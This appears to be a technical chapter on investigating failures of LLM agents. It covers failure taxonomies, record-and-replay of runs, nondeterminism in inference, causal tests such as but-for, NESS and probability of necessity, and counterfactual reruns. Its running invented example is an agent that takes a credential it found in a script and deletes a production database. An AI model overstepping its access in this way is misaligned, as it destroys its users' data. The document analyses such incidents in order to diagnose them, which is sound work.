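Researchers often label the type of error, either along with its location or instead of it. The best-known scheme is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. It has 14 types of failure in three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and missing or incorrect verification of results. The researchers derived the types from 150 logs. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes the full collection as 1,642 logs from seven frameworks, labeled by a language model.

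Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that nobody can tell from a finished transcript whether something caused the failure or merely occurred alongside it. For example, a reader who knows that a run failed and sees that no agent checked the final answer may blame the missing check. But Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that, according to the MAST paper itself, verification failures "appear frequently even in successful runs". A better judge, human or model, wouldn't remove the problem, because the transcript doesn't record what would have happened otherwise.

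The simplest check is to count the supposed error in successful runs too, just as a count of over-broad credentials needs a comparison with projects in which nothing went wrong. Whoever does the counting shouldn't know how each run ended, since people search harder for mistakes when they know a run failed. The check takes little work if developers have kept their successful runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) includes a comparison of MAST labels in successful and failed runs of one system.

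A large difference makes an error more suspicious but doesn't prove that it caused the failures. Agents both repeat themselves more and fail more on hard tasks, so repetition could be common in failed runs without causing any of them. It could also be a consequence of the real mistake, like the recovery attempts after the wrong click.

A small difference between failed and successful runs, on the other hand, doesn't show that a missing check was unimportant. A final check can help only if there is a mistake for it to catch. Suppose half of 1,000 runs include a final check. In each half, 200 runs fail for reasons that no check could detect, and another 50 contain a mistake that a check might catch. The check catches 40 of the 50 in its half, so 210 runs fail with a check and 250 fail without one. The check is then missing from 54 percent of all failed runs and 46 percent of all successful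 ones. Its absence looks like a minor factor, although the check rescued four out of five runs it could have rescued. To see this, an analyst would have to compare only the runs that contained a catchable mistake, which requires someone to have identified those mistakes correctly.

### What reading can settle

The log is still useful as a record of events. It gives the order and time of every tool call, and a cause has to come before its effect. If a user says that the agent ignored his warning, but the log shows that he sent it two minutes after the delete command, his account is wrong. If the hosting company says that the user must have pasted in the production password, but the log shows the agent reading a credential from a script, that account is wrong too. One reliable entry is enough to refute an explanation in this way, but supporting one requires a claim about what would have happened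 otherwise.

Reading the log can reveal the decisive step only if the log records it. Naagarajan and Streif gave the Mistral judge 660 complete transcripts from τ-bench and asked how likely each run was to have failed. It gave 640 of them the maximum score of 100, including all 64 that had succeeded. The model was fairly small and had a single prompt, but the task was also unfair, because success depended on the final state of the database and a successful run could end with the same polite handover as a failed one.

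Investigators also get their hypotheses from reading the log, and a judge that is wrong half the time can still save them work by proposing several steps instead of one. Zhao and colleagues tested a ranking method that uses no language model, only features of how the run was executed. It put the labeled step among its top three about 10 percentage points more often than a ranking by position did, although its advantage for the top choice alone was too small to distinguish from chance. For the invented deletion, a shortlist might contain the step where the agent took the credential, its guess about what the credential could reach, and the delete command it sent without checking the database's name. Each suggests a specific change that an investigator could make before letting the agent continue, provided she can first restore the system to its state at that step.

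## Restoring the state of an incident and replaying it

Replaying a run means re-executing it from its record so that it reaches the same states as before. An investigator can stop the replay just before a suspicious step and let the agent continue from there. She has to check that the restored state matches the original, because any difference may explain what the agent does next.

### Where the method comes from

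Programmers developed record and replay for bugs that appear in one run of a program and vanish in the next. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a tool that Mozilla's developers wanted for debugging Firefox. rr relies on a processor mostly doing the same thing when it gets the same inputs.

The debugger rr draws a boundary around the program and leaves the operating system outside. During the original run, it saves everything that crosses into the program, such as the contents of a file. It also saves anything inside the boundary that could vary, such as when the computer switches from one part of the program to another. During replay, rr gives the program the saved file contents at the same point instead of opening the file again. If the recording is complete, the program passes through the same states. On the workloads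 that mattered most to rr's developers, programs took less than twice as long to run with it.

When several parts of a program run at once, the result can depend on which part reaches shared memory first. Removing this variation is easier than recording it, so rr runs only one part at a time.

### Replaying an agent from its record

For an agent, the boundary goes around the scaffold. The model's responses and the tools' results come from outside. An older tool already worked in much the same way for ordinary programs: Guo, Wang and colleagues, in *R2*, logged the results of selected functions and returned them from the log during replay. In the invented deletion, the procedure would look like this:

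1. During the original run, the scaffold saves every model response and tool result in order, along with its own version and settings and the project's files as they were at the start.
2. The investigator restores those files and starts the same version of the scaffold.
3. Whenever the scaffold calls the model or a tool, the replay software returns the saved answer. The login fails again, and the search finds the same credential again.
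4. Before it returns an answer, the software compares the scaffold's request with the recorded one. If they differ, it stops, because the saved answer belongs to a different request.
5. The investigator halts the replay just before the delete command.

Replaying the record works even if the model and the outside services would behave differently today. According to *Repair or Resample?* (2026), the scaffold must behave the same way given the same inputs, and the record must include every response, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the state. Memory addresses and network delays don't have to match those in the original run.

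Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, tested a tool of this kind on six recorded failures. Full replay made no model calls and gave identical results 20 times in a row, though the model responses in these tests were simulated. Recording added 23 millionths of a second per call, so the slowdown is hardly a reason not to record agents.

A full replay takes every decision from the record, so it can confirm that the record is complete enough to reproduce the run, but it can't show what the agent would have done in other circumstances. To find that out, the investigator has to run the model live from the restored state and control everything else that can vary.

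### What can vary from run to run

Several of these sources involve random numbers, which a program usually generates by a fixed rule from a starting number called a seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence, but the next number a program gets also depends on how many it has already used.

| Source of variation | Example | How to handle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token sampling | The software picks each of the model's tokens partly at random | Return the saved response; in a live continuation, fix the seed or run many continuations |
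| Rounding in the model's arithmetic | Other users' requests change the order of additions | Use inference software that fixes the order |
| Tool failures | A request to the hosting company times out | Return the saved error, or reproduce the failure in a simulation |
| Clocks | A login expires after an hour | Return the saved time or freeze the clock |
| Random streams | A tool picks a name for a temporary file | Save the stream's position as well as its seed |
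| Order of events | Two agents write to the same file | Save the order and enforce it |
| The outside world | The hosting company has since changed its software | Return saved results or build a copy of the old system |

Saved tool results are of limited use once the model runs live. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that a fixed list of responses isn't enough if the agent makes different requests. For example, the restored agent might check the database's name before deleting it. The original agent never did this, so the record contains no answer. The investigator needs either a working copy of the tool or a rule for requests that aren't in the record. A careless rule, such as returning an error, could itself change what the agent does.

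### Why a model varies even at temperature 0

Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested this by asking a large Qwen model 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then differed on Feynman's birthplace, with 992 continuing "Queens, New York" and 8 "New York City".

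The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 disappears in the rounding. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. A shared server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the server splits up its sums. One user's answer therefore depends slightly on how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards then builds on different text.

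A change from "Queens" to "New York City" is harmless, but an agent might choose a different command, and then the tools would return different results too.

Batch-invariant inference removes this source of variation by adding the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With it, all 1,000 answers were identical. Variation has other sources too. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports that repeating a computation in the same process gave exactly the same numbers at only 30 percent of positions in the text. The researchers traced the problem to one routine in a software library, and after they switched it off, every position matched.

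### What repeatable inference costs

Thinking Machines Lab needed 42 seconds to produce repeatable output for a set of requests that normally took 26. Later work on the serving program SGLang reduced the extra time from about 62 percent to about 34 percent, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). The slowdown can be much larger on a busy server. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request for repeatable output among 11 slowed the whole batch and cut the server's throughput by 56 percent.

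Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, measured losses of up to 74 percent and avoided much of that loss by keeping the fast standard routines but filling every batch to the same size with dummy entries while the model generates text. This keeps the order of additions the same, and it produced 15 to 324 percent more output than batch-invariant inference. The method works badly when few requests are active, because most of the batch is then padding, but it could suit an investigator who runs hundreds of continuations at once. Exact reproduction is guaranteed only with the same hardware, software and division of the model among processors, so a company that replaces its servers may be unable to reproduce last year's run exactly.

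Some developers now claim that making a model's computation repeatable adds little overhead. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, describes doing so in both training and use with "minimal performance overhead".

Exact repetition is thus realistic for someone who runs an open-weight model on her own machines. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) found that a local model replayed exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed seed. Users of hosted models have much less control, and with some models they may not be able to set the temperature. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent identical requests with identical seeds to a hosted model, none of four comparable pairs of responses matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls matched. Four pairs is a very small sample, and the provider may have ignored the seed, but an outside investigator couldn't have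 told whether it had.

### When replay is impossible

Customers of a hosted model never have a copy of it. If its developer withdraws the version that caused an incident, customers can still replay the saved responses, but they can't test what that version would have done with a narrower credential. They could run a newer model from the restored state, but its behavior would be weak evidence about the old one. Only the developer could run the test, and only if it had kept the old model and a way to run it.

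Tools with irreversible effects cause a different problem, because restoring the agent's files doesn't undo a sent email or a payment. *ACRFence* (2026) connects this to the "output commit problem", the long-standing difficulty of returning a system to an earlier state after it has sent output elsewhere. Agents make this worse because they may not repeat a request exactly. Outside services often recognize and ignore a repeated request, but in the paper's experiments agents wrote different tool calls after a restore, and the duplicate checks missed them. A restored agent that rewords a payment request could therefore pay a supplier twice.

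An investigator should therefore keep a restored agent away from live systems. Shah's method uses imitations instead of real tools that have side effects. For the hypothetical deletion, imitating the hosting company's software might be enough, since the agent saw only a list of databases and the reply to its command. But the imitation would have to return the names in their original order, because the agent took the first one. If nobody saved that list and the hosting company can't reconstruct it, no replay can reproduce what the agent saw at that step.

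### Exact replay and agreement in distribution

In exact replay, every step of the continuation from the restored state is identical to the original. A weaker standard is agreement in distribution, which allows individual continuations to differ but requires each outcome to be as probable as it was from the original state. For example, if the agent would have deleted the database in 30 percent of continuations from the original state, it should also do so in 30 percent of continuations from the restored one.

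How closely a replay must match the original run depends on the investigator's question. She needs an exact replay to find out whether the same run, with the same random draws, would have ended differently if the software had asked for confirmation. If she wants to know whether a confirmation would have made the deletion less likely, the replay only has to match the original in distribution, but she has to run many continuations with and without the confirmation. With a hosted model, she may be able to test only the second question.

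Agreement in distribution is hard to check for a real incident because the incident happened only once. A single deletion is compatible with a deletion probability of 5 percent or 95 percent. An investigator can, however, reach the same point another way, for instance by re-executing the run from the beginning, and compare the continuations from there with those from the restored snapshot.

### Identical snapshots that replayed differently

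Pakhomov and Nijkamp of Salesforce argue that investigators should measure whether a restoration worked instead of assuming it. Their measure, which they call a replay certificate, is the rate at which continuations from a restored state agree with a reference run when a fixed procedure chooses the actions in both. The investigator decides beforehand what rate her question requires. They found no such measurement reported for any of the earlier methods they reviewed, including the replay used to produce the injected errors in Who&When Pro.

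An experiment by Pakhomov and Nijkamp shows how a restoration can go wrong unnoticed. They saved a snapshot of each of 24 states from the middle of runs in AgentCE-Bench, a simulated environment for testing agents. A script programmed with the right actions then continued from each state and tried again whenever a tool failed. The tools failed at random, in 5 percent of calls in one condition and 20 percent in the other. The researchers compared the snapshots by their hashes, short fingerprints that change if the data changes, and found that the restored copies of each state all had the same hash.

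They first ran the experiment without setting a seed. The five copies of a state had different tool failures in 17 of the 24 states at the lower failure rate and in 22 at the higher rate. They then repeated the experiment with a fixed seed for each state.

| What they compared, with a fixed seed | States that differed, 5% failures | States that differed, 20% failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two fresh runs | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
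| Live run and a state rebuilt by re-executing the earlier steps | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Five restored snapshots with one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Live run and a restored snapshot | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Live run and a restored snapshot that included the random stream's position | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

In the fourth row, the restored copies differed from the live run because their random number stream restarted. For example, if the live run had used 40 random numbers by the time of the snapshot, it would continue with number 41, while every copy would start again at number 1. The copies therefore met the same tool failures as one another, but not the same ones as the live run. They matched the live run hardly better than they would have with unrelated random numbers, which would have made about 45 and 84 percent of states differ.

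Fixing the seed, a common way to make runs repeatable, made the copies consistent with one another here, so comparing only the copies couldn't reveal the mistake. The hashes couldn't reveal it either, because they can only detect changes to data that was saved. In a separate check, they detected all 45 changes that the researchers made to saved data.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp chose the condition with one seed per state as their main result after seeing the data. The alternative, a single seed for all states, produced 18 and 24 differences, so their choice made the problem look smaller.

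The experiment used a script, not a language model. The script kept trying until each tool worked, so the final grade never changed, and comparing only the grades would have made the restoration look perfect. The experiment did not measure whether such differences would change a real agent's behavior. They seem likely to in some cases, since the invented deletion began when a login failed and the agent looked for another way in. The full agreement in the last row also holds only for this script, and a different one might depend on something else that the snapshot left out.

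They found a similar fault in AppWorld, another simulated environment. After they copied back the saved database files, the program kept using an old copy in memory and reported no error. They noticed only because they compared the restored state with the saved one.

### Checking every observation

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) avoids most of these problems by design. Its environment, OpsWorld, simulates the back office of an online shop, where an agent refunds customers, cancels orders and corrects the inventory. OpsWorld's tools always give the same result for the same state and request, so there are no random failures to reproduce. To restore a state, the software reruns every recorded action from the beginning, then checks that each tool result matches the original byte for byte before anyone changes anything.

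This check compares the restored run with the run under investigation, whereas comparing restored copies with one another could miss a mistake they all share. An investigator of a real incident can use this check if the log contains full tool results and she has a working copy of the tools. She would learn from a mismatch at step 12 that something is missing from the restored state, before she draws any conclusion from step 13. A perfect match is weaker evidence of an accurate restoration in her case than in OpsWorld, because real tools can depend on conditions that haven't yet shown up in any result.

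Even in OpsWorld, only the environment is restored exactly. The agent's model generates new text after the restoration, and its actions may differ each time. Canale and Soulis therefore run five continuations from each restored state, both with the agent's original action and with a replacement.

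## But-for causation when the same agent can act differently on each run

Suppose an investigator restores an agent to the moment before it searched for a credential and runs it five times from there. The agent deletes the database in two runs and asks the developer for help in the other three. It isn't enough to ask whether the database would have survived under different conditions, because it sometimes survives under the same ones. Lawyers and philosophers developed this but-for test with definite outcomes in mind, so it needs some changes to work for agents.

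### The test in law and philosophy

A but-for cause is a condition without which the outcome would not have happened. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this is by far the dominant explicit test in English and American law for whether an act in fact caused a harm. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on the same idea in 1973. In his theory, when two events have both happened, the second depends on the first if the second would not have happened without the first.

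Lewis also held the past fixed until just before the imagined change. When we imagine the credential missing from the script, we shouldn't also imagine that the programmer who left it there was less busy that week. Lewis excluded this kind of backwards reasoning, called "backtracking", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains. An investigator holds the past fixed in a real system by restoring a saved state and editing one file.

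She also has to decide what replaces the condition she removes. In an example from the legal literature, a defendant destroys a ship's life preserver and a sailor later drowns. Without the defendant's act, the preserver might have been hanging in its place, or heavy seas might have destroyed it anyway. In the invented deletion, "without the credential" could mean an empty script, a script with a narrower credential, or a note telling readers to ask for access, and an agent may react differently to each.

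Too many factors also pass the but-for test. The deletion would not have occurred without electricity, or if the company had never been founded. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré wanted to separate causes from mere conditions among the factors necessary for a harm. Lipton notes in *Causation Outside the Law* (1992) that they based this distinction on ordinary causal judgments. In a 2005 encyclopedia entry, Honoré writes that the most persuasive explanations point to something abnormal, or to a deliberate act meant to bring the outcome about. By that standard, a powerful credential in a script may count as a cause at a careful company, where it is abnormal, but only as a background condition at a careless one.

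### Two sufficient causes, and one that acts first

The but-for test gives the wrong answer when two causes are each enough on their own. If two huntsmen shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, he would still have died if only one had fired, so the test counts neither shot as a cause. The same happens if two agents each send a valid delete command for the same database at the same time.

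The but-for test also fails when one cause pre-empts another, acting before the other can. Suppose agents A and B both plan to delete a database. A sends its command, and B sees this in a shared log and stops. If A had done nothing, B would have deleted the database, so the loss didn't depend on A's command, even though that command caused it.

Lewis dealt with pre-emption by looking for a chain of events, each depending on the one before. A's command started a deletion job at the hosting company. B had already given up by the time that job was running, so the loss depended on the job, and the job depended on A's command. No such chain leads from B to the loss.

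The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a different fix, the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that together guaranteed the outcome, and the rest of the set would not have guaranteed it alone. When A's and B's commands arrive together, A's command, a valid credential and the lack of a confirmation step are enough to destroy the database. Without A's command, the other two conditions are not enough, so A's command is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is B's. In the pre-emption case, B never sent a command, so its plan does not belong to any such set. Honoré counts himself and Hart among the supporters of this kind of test.

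NESS relies on general rules about which conditions are sufficient for which outcomes. Honoré reports the objection that reliable rules of this sort exist mainly for inorganic physical processes and not for human decisions. An agent incident involves something like each. The hosting company's software deletes whatever a valid command names, so NESS works well from the command onwards. Nobody knows a set of prompts and files that guarantees the model will write the command, so NESS is much less help with the model's decision to write it.

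The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl repaired the but-for test by modeling the incident as variables linked by equations. Their definition of "actual causation" lets the analyst freeze some other facts as they really were before removing the suspected cause. In the pre-emption case, she freezes the fact that B sent nothing and then removes A's command. The database survives, so A's command was an actual cause. In Halpern's 2015 version, two simultaneous commands are each part of a joint cause. In a replay, an investigator can freeze B's inaction by blocking its tool calls.

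But freezing facts can also produce false causes. Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that the strategy counterfactual accounts use for these cases goes wrong for "switches", which only select one of two routes to the same result. For example, a hosting company may pass each command to one of two identical servers. If the first server deletes the database and we freeze the fact that the second received nothing, the choice of the first looks like a cause of the deletion, even though the second would also have deleted the database.

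### When removing a condition changes a probability

Chance creates a separate problem. Lewis imagined a bomb that explodes if a Geiger counter next to a radioactive source registers enough clicks within ten minutes. Somebody turns a dial so that fewer clicks are needed, and the bomb goes off. It might have gone off anyway, so we can't say that it wouldn't have exploded without her act. Lewis still counted her act as a cause, because an explosion would have been much less likely without it. According to the encyclopedia's *Causation in the Law* entry, courts have in effect done something similar when it is impossible to prove that an act was necessary for the harm. They ask whether the act was necessary for the harm to have been as likely as it was.

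Agents are like the bomb in this respect. Suppose the investigator reruns the invented case many times from a restored state, deciding at random each time whether the script contains the credential. With the credential, the agent deletes the production database in 30 percent of reruns (p₁ = 0.30). Without it, the agent sometimes finds another way in and deletes the database in 6 percent (p₀ = 0.06).

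The but-for test still gives a definite answer for some conditions. If the hosting company's software had refused every deletion by an agent, p₀ would be 0 whatever the model did, so the lack of such a rule is a but-for cause of every deletion by an agent. The effect of a permission is therefore much easier to establish than that of a sentence in the prompt, which may only change the probability of a bad decision.

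### Bounds on the probability of necessity

The probability of necessity is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the condition, given that both occurred. No experiment can measure it directly, because no single run can take place both with and without the condition. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how much experiments can still reveal about it.

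However, we can assume that the chance events in each run determine what would happen in either case. Every run then belongs to one of four groups, whose shares add up to 1.

| Share of runs | With the credential | Without the credential |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | Deletion | Deletion |
| b | Deletion | No deletion |
| c | No deletion | Deletion |
| d | No deletion | No deletion |

The agent deletes the database in a share p₁ = a + b of reruns with the credential and a share p₀ = a + c of reruns without it. In the actual incident, the credential was present and the agent deleted the database, so the incident belongs to group a or group b. The credential was necessary only in group b, so the probability of necessity (PN) is b/(a + b), or b/p₁.

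The reruns don't reveal b, but they limit it:

1. Since a is part of p₀, it can't be larger than p₀. And since b = p₁ − a, b must be at least p₁ − p₀.
2. Groups b and d contain all the runs that would end without a deletion if the credential were missing, so b + d = 1 − p₀. That means b can't be larger than 1 − p₀.

Dividing both limits by p₁ gives:

(p₁ − p₀)/p₁ ≤ PN ≤ (1 − p₀)/p₁

If the lower limit is negative, we replace it with 0, and if the upper limit is above 1, we replace it with 1.

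For the test-database example, the lower limit is (0.30 − 0.06)/0.30 = 0.80. The upper limit comes to about 3.1, so we cap it at 1. Given that the agent deleted the database with the credential present, the probability that the database would have survived without the credential is at least 80 percent.

In an example with 100 runs, 30 would end in a deletion if the agent had the credential, and 6 would if it didn't. If those 6 are all among the 30, the credential was necessary for 24 of the 30 deletions, or 80 percent. If none of them are, it was necessary for all 30. Reruns would show the same deletion rates in both cases, so the share remains uncertain.

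The upper limit is useful only when failures are common. With p₁ = 0.90 and p₀ = 0.50, PN must lie between 0.44 and 0.56.

PN is exactly 0.80 if the credential never prevents a deletion, so that group c is empty. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity, and epidemiologists call it "no prevention". It could be false here. Without the credential, the agent might search for longer, find an administrator's password and use it to delete the database. With the credential, the agent in the same run might have stopped searching early, read the list of databases more carefully and not deleted anything. The assumption would clearly be wrong if p₀ were higher than p₁, but it can also be wrong when p₀ is lower.

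### Which runs resemble the incident

The bounds can be much tighter if the investigator knows more about the case. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, derived narrower bounds from additional measurements on each case. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) derives them from incomplete knowledge of how the variables affect one another.

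Suppose that the agent's login fails with a timeout in half of all runs and with a rejected password in the other half. After a timeout, the agent deletes the database in 50 percent of runs with the credential and 2 percent without it. After a rejected password, it does so in 10 percent of runs, with or without the credential. The averages are still 30 percent with the credential and 6 percent without it. But the lower limit for PN is 0.96 if the incident log shows a timeout and 0 if it shows a rejected password. An investigator who restores the state after the login error gets the right figure automatically, because every rerun starts from the error that occurred in the incident.

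Reruns that don't resemble the incident can be badly misleading. Tian and Pearl invented a drug trial in which 16 of 1,000 patients die when researchers give them the drug and 14 of 1,000 die when they don't. From the trial alone, the lower limit for PN is 0.125. Among 2,000 people who choose for themselves whether to take the drug, 2 of the 1,000 users die and 28 of the 1,000 non-users die. The trial implies that if none of these 2,000 people took the drug, 1.4 percent would die, which is 28 people. The non-users already account for all 28, so both users who died must have died because of the drug. PN is 1 for them because the people who chose the drug were unlike the average patient in the trial.

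A developer could make the same mistake by rerunning an agent in a tidy sample project. If the users who lost their data all had disorganized projects full of old scripts, the average effect in the sample project is weak evidence of what happened to them.

### Failures too rare to reproduce

A deletion rate of 30 percent would be extraordinarily high for a product that people use every day. Suppose instead that the agent deletes the database in 1 of 500 runs. The probability that 100 reruns all finish without a deletion is (499/500)¹⁰⁰, or about 82 percent. The investigator would need about 1,500 reruns for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one deletion. At the same rate, customers who start 10,000 such runs a day would lose about 20 databases a day.

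Failure to reproduce the incident is therefore weak evidence that the agent was not at fault. An investigator might start out thinking it equally likely that the agent deletes the database at this rate or that it never does, in which case somebody else may have sent the command. After 100 reruns without a deletion, she should lower the probability that the agent deletes the database at this rate from 50 percent to about 45 percent.

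Clean reruns are evidence against a high failure rate. If the true rate were 30 percent, ten clean reruns in a row would occur only about 3 percent of the time. As a rule of thumb, after n clean reruns the investigator can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 3/n. A hundred clean reruns put it below about 3 percent, which is still consistent with a rate of 1 in 500.

It takes even more reruns to show that a condition mattered. Suppose the investigator already knows that p₁ is 1 in 500 and wants to show that PN is at least 0.80. She has to show that p₀ is no more than 1 in 2,500, which takes about 7,500 reruns without the condition, all of them clean. If she stops after 1,500 clean reruns, she can't rule out that p₀ is as high as p₁, so the lower limit for PN may still be 0.

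An investigator can save a lot of work by restarting the agent from a later state. Suppose the agent finds the credential in 1 of 50 runs and then deletes the database in 1 of 10 of those. If she starts just after it has found the credential, 29 reruns give a 95 percent chance of at least one deletion. But these reruns can only test conditions that matter after that point, so they can't show whether different instructions would have kept the agent from searching the project's files.

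### The same run with the same luck

All these reruns draw fresh random numbers. To learn how this particular run would have ended, the investigator would need to reuse its original random numbers and change only the credential.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how continuing with the original randomness differs from continuing with fresh randomness. A model says that its favorite color is blue and that blue is the color of the sea. Someone then replaces "blue" with "purple" and lets the model continue from there. With fresh randomness, the model may thank the user for asking, but with the original randomness it keeps the form of its first answer and writes that purple is the color of lavender.

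Reusing the original seed isn't enough, because the edited text may have a different number of tokens, and every later token would then get the wrong random numbers. Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at every token instead. They also need a rule for how random numbers turn probabilities into a choice, and for this they use the Gumbel-max method:

chosen token = the token t with the largest value of log Dₜ + Uₜ

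Dₜ is the probability that the model gives to token t, and Uₜ is a random number drawn separately for each token from the Gumbel distribution, which has a lopsided bell shape. With this distribution, each token t is chosen with probability exactly Dₜ. We ask what would have happened under another prompt by computing the new probabilities and keeping the old random numbers.

Suppose the agent makes only one choice, between "delete" and "ask", and the random numbers were 1.5 for "delete" and 0.2 for "ask".

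| | Total for "delete" | Total for "ask" | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the credential | log 0.30 + 1.5 = 0.30 | log 0.70 + 0.2 = −0.16 | Delete |
| Without the credential | log 0.06 + 1.5 = −1.31 | log 0.94 + 0.2 = 0.14 | Ask |

In this run the credential was a but-for cause. If the random number for "delete" had been 3.5, "delete" would have won in both rows, and the credential would have made no difference.

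### Why the answer depends on the sampler

The Gumbel-max method has a property that Chatzi and colleagues call counterfactual stability. The sampled token can change only to one whose probability has risen relative to the original's. With only two options, removing the credential can't turn "ask" into "delete", because it makes "delete" less probable. Group c is therefore empty, and PN is exactly 0.80.

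Another sampler could use one random number between 0 and 1. With the credential, it returns "delete" if the number is below 0.30, and without the credential, if the number is above 0.94. The rule is odd, but it gives the same deletion rates of 30 and 6 percent. No number leads to "delete" in both cases, so the credential was necessary for every deletion made with it, and PN is 1. We can't tell the two samplers apart by rerunning the agent with fresh randomness. PN could therefore still be anywhere between the bounds of 0.80 and 1, and Gumbel-max gives a single value only by assumption.

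In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) note more generally that two causal models can agree on the result of every intervention and still disagree about what would have happened in a particular case. They justify their choice of a Gumbel model mainly by precedent, since psychologists and economists have long used models of this kind for human choices. That is a fair reason for researchers to start with the model, but I wouldn't want a court to rely on it.

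A developer whose server uses Gumbel-max, and who saved the generator's state, doesn't have to assume anything about the sampler. The answer is then correct for that software, but it may depend on a programming detail unrelated to how the model evaluated the situation. Developers also often restrict sampling to the most probable tokens, and Chatzi and colleagues point out that counterfactual stability may then fail.

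Most investigators will have only the text. Ravfogel and colleagues infer which random numbers could have produced it and draw from those. As *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes, such counterfactuals always make the observed token more probable, which pulls the result toward what happened. In the two-option example, 6 percent of fresh reruns without the credential end in a deletion. With random numbers inferred from the agent's deletion of the database, the figure is 0.06/0.30, or 20 percent. Both figures are correct answers to different questions, so a report that gives one of them should state whether the investigator used fresh or inferred random numbers.

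Reusing the same random numbers also becomes less meaningful as a run gets longer. Chatzi and colleagues had a small Llama model write a story about a Captain Lyra who finds treasure and loses everything. They then changed her name to Maeve and kept the random numbers. The first sentences stayed almost the same, but the new story ended with Maeve reunited with her lost love. Once two texts diverge, the same random number picks unrelated words in each. Shah describes sharing random numbers between diverging agent runs as hard and leaves it for later work.

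### Whether a raised probability is enough for blame

An engineer deciding what to fix doesn't need PN. Moving the credential out of the script cuts deletions from 30 to 6 percent, which is a good reason to move it. People assigning blame do need PN, because they are asking about a loss that has already happened.

Some legal economists would say that raising the probability of harm is enough for blame, because liability exists to give people a reason to take precautions. On this view, the law should treat any act that made the harm more likely as a cause of it. This suits agents quite well, because a model developer can make a bad guess rarer but can't rule it out. If victims had to prove what one run would have done with the same luck, hardly anyone would be liable. Courts have also often accepted a relative risk, p₁/p₀, above 2 as proof of causation, and in the example it is 5. Tian and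 Pearl show that this rule is cautious if the comparison is free of confounding, because PN must then be above 0.5.

The opposing view is that it is just to punish people or make them pay compensation only if they really caused the harm. A condition can raise the probability of a harm and still play no part in it. In Honoré's example, someone wrongfully blocks a path, and a walker has to take a more dangerous route along a canal. We blame the person who blocked the path if she slips and falls in, but if a passer-by throws her in, we blame the passer-by, even though the blocked path made an injury more likely in both cases. Similarly, an exposed credential may raise the risk of a deletion from 6 to 30 percent, but it didn't cause this deletion if the log shows that the agent used a password the user had pasted into the request.

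The way courts treat pre-emption weakens another objection critics can raise, that with a PN of 0.80, one defendant in five would pay for a loss that would have happened anyway. In the runs where the agent would have deleted the database without the credential, it would have done so by finding another way in. That is pre-emption, as when a fire burns down a house minutes before a second fire would have. Courts hold the person whose fire arrived first responsible.

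So the opponents of probability-raising are right that reruns alone can't justify blame, but PN doesn't supply the justification either. It matters more whether the harm came from the risk that somebody created, and investigators can often establish that from the log. In the invented case, the log shows that the agent sent the delete command with the credential from the script. The company that left the credential there can't excuse itself by pointing out that the agent might have found another one. It also can't blame the agent, since in law only people and organizations can be responsible. It can still argue that the hosting company and the developer created risks that contributed to the same loss.

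## Rerunning an incident with one thing changed

An investigator needs two batches of reruns to compare how often the agent in the invented deletion destroys the database with and without the exposed credential. In both, the agent continues from a restored state, but in the counterfactual reruns the credential has been removed and nothing else has changed.

### The procedure

1. Choose the outcome to count, such as the loss of the production database, and the one thing to change. Write both down first, since anyone who tries enough outcomes and changes will find a difference by luck.
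2. Restore the system to its state just before the suspected step, and check that state against the log.
3. Make the change and let the agent continue on its own until it finishes or reaches a limit on steps. Repeat this many times from the same state, with fresh random numbers.
4. Do the same with nothing changed. These are the placebo reruns, which measure how often the outcome changes by chance.
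5. Subtract one rate from the other, and report the difference with an interval that shows how far chance could have moved it.

If the agent deletes the database in 30 of 100 placebo reruns and in 6 of 100 reruns without the credential, the difference is 24 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from about 14 to 34. With only five reruns of each kind, an investigator might see two deletions among the placebo reruns and none among the others, an observed difference of 40 points. But even if the credential made no difference, two deletions among ten reruns would both fall in the placebo group 22 percent of the time.

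The investigator should compare the changed reruns with placebo reruns, in which nothing is changed, rather than with the original incident. The incident is a single run, chosen only because it went badly, so a second attempt will often look like an improvement. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs from a random step and changed nothing, 27.7 percent of the continuations succeeded. Without placebo reruns, an investigator could have credited these recoveries to a useless change.

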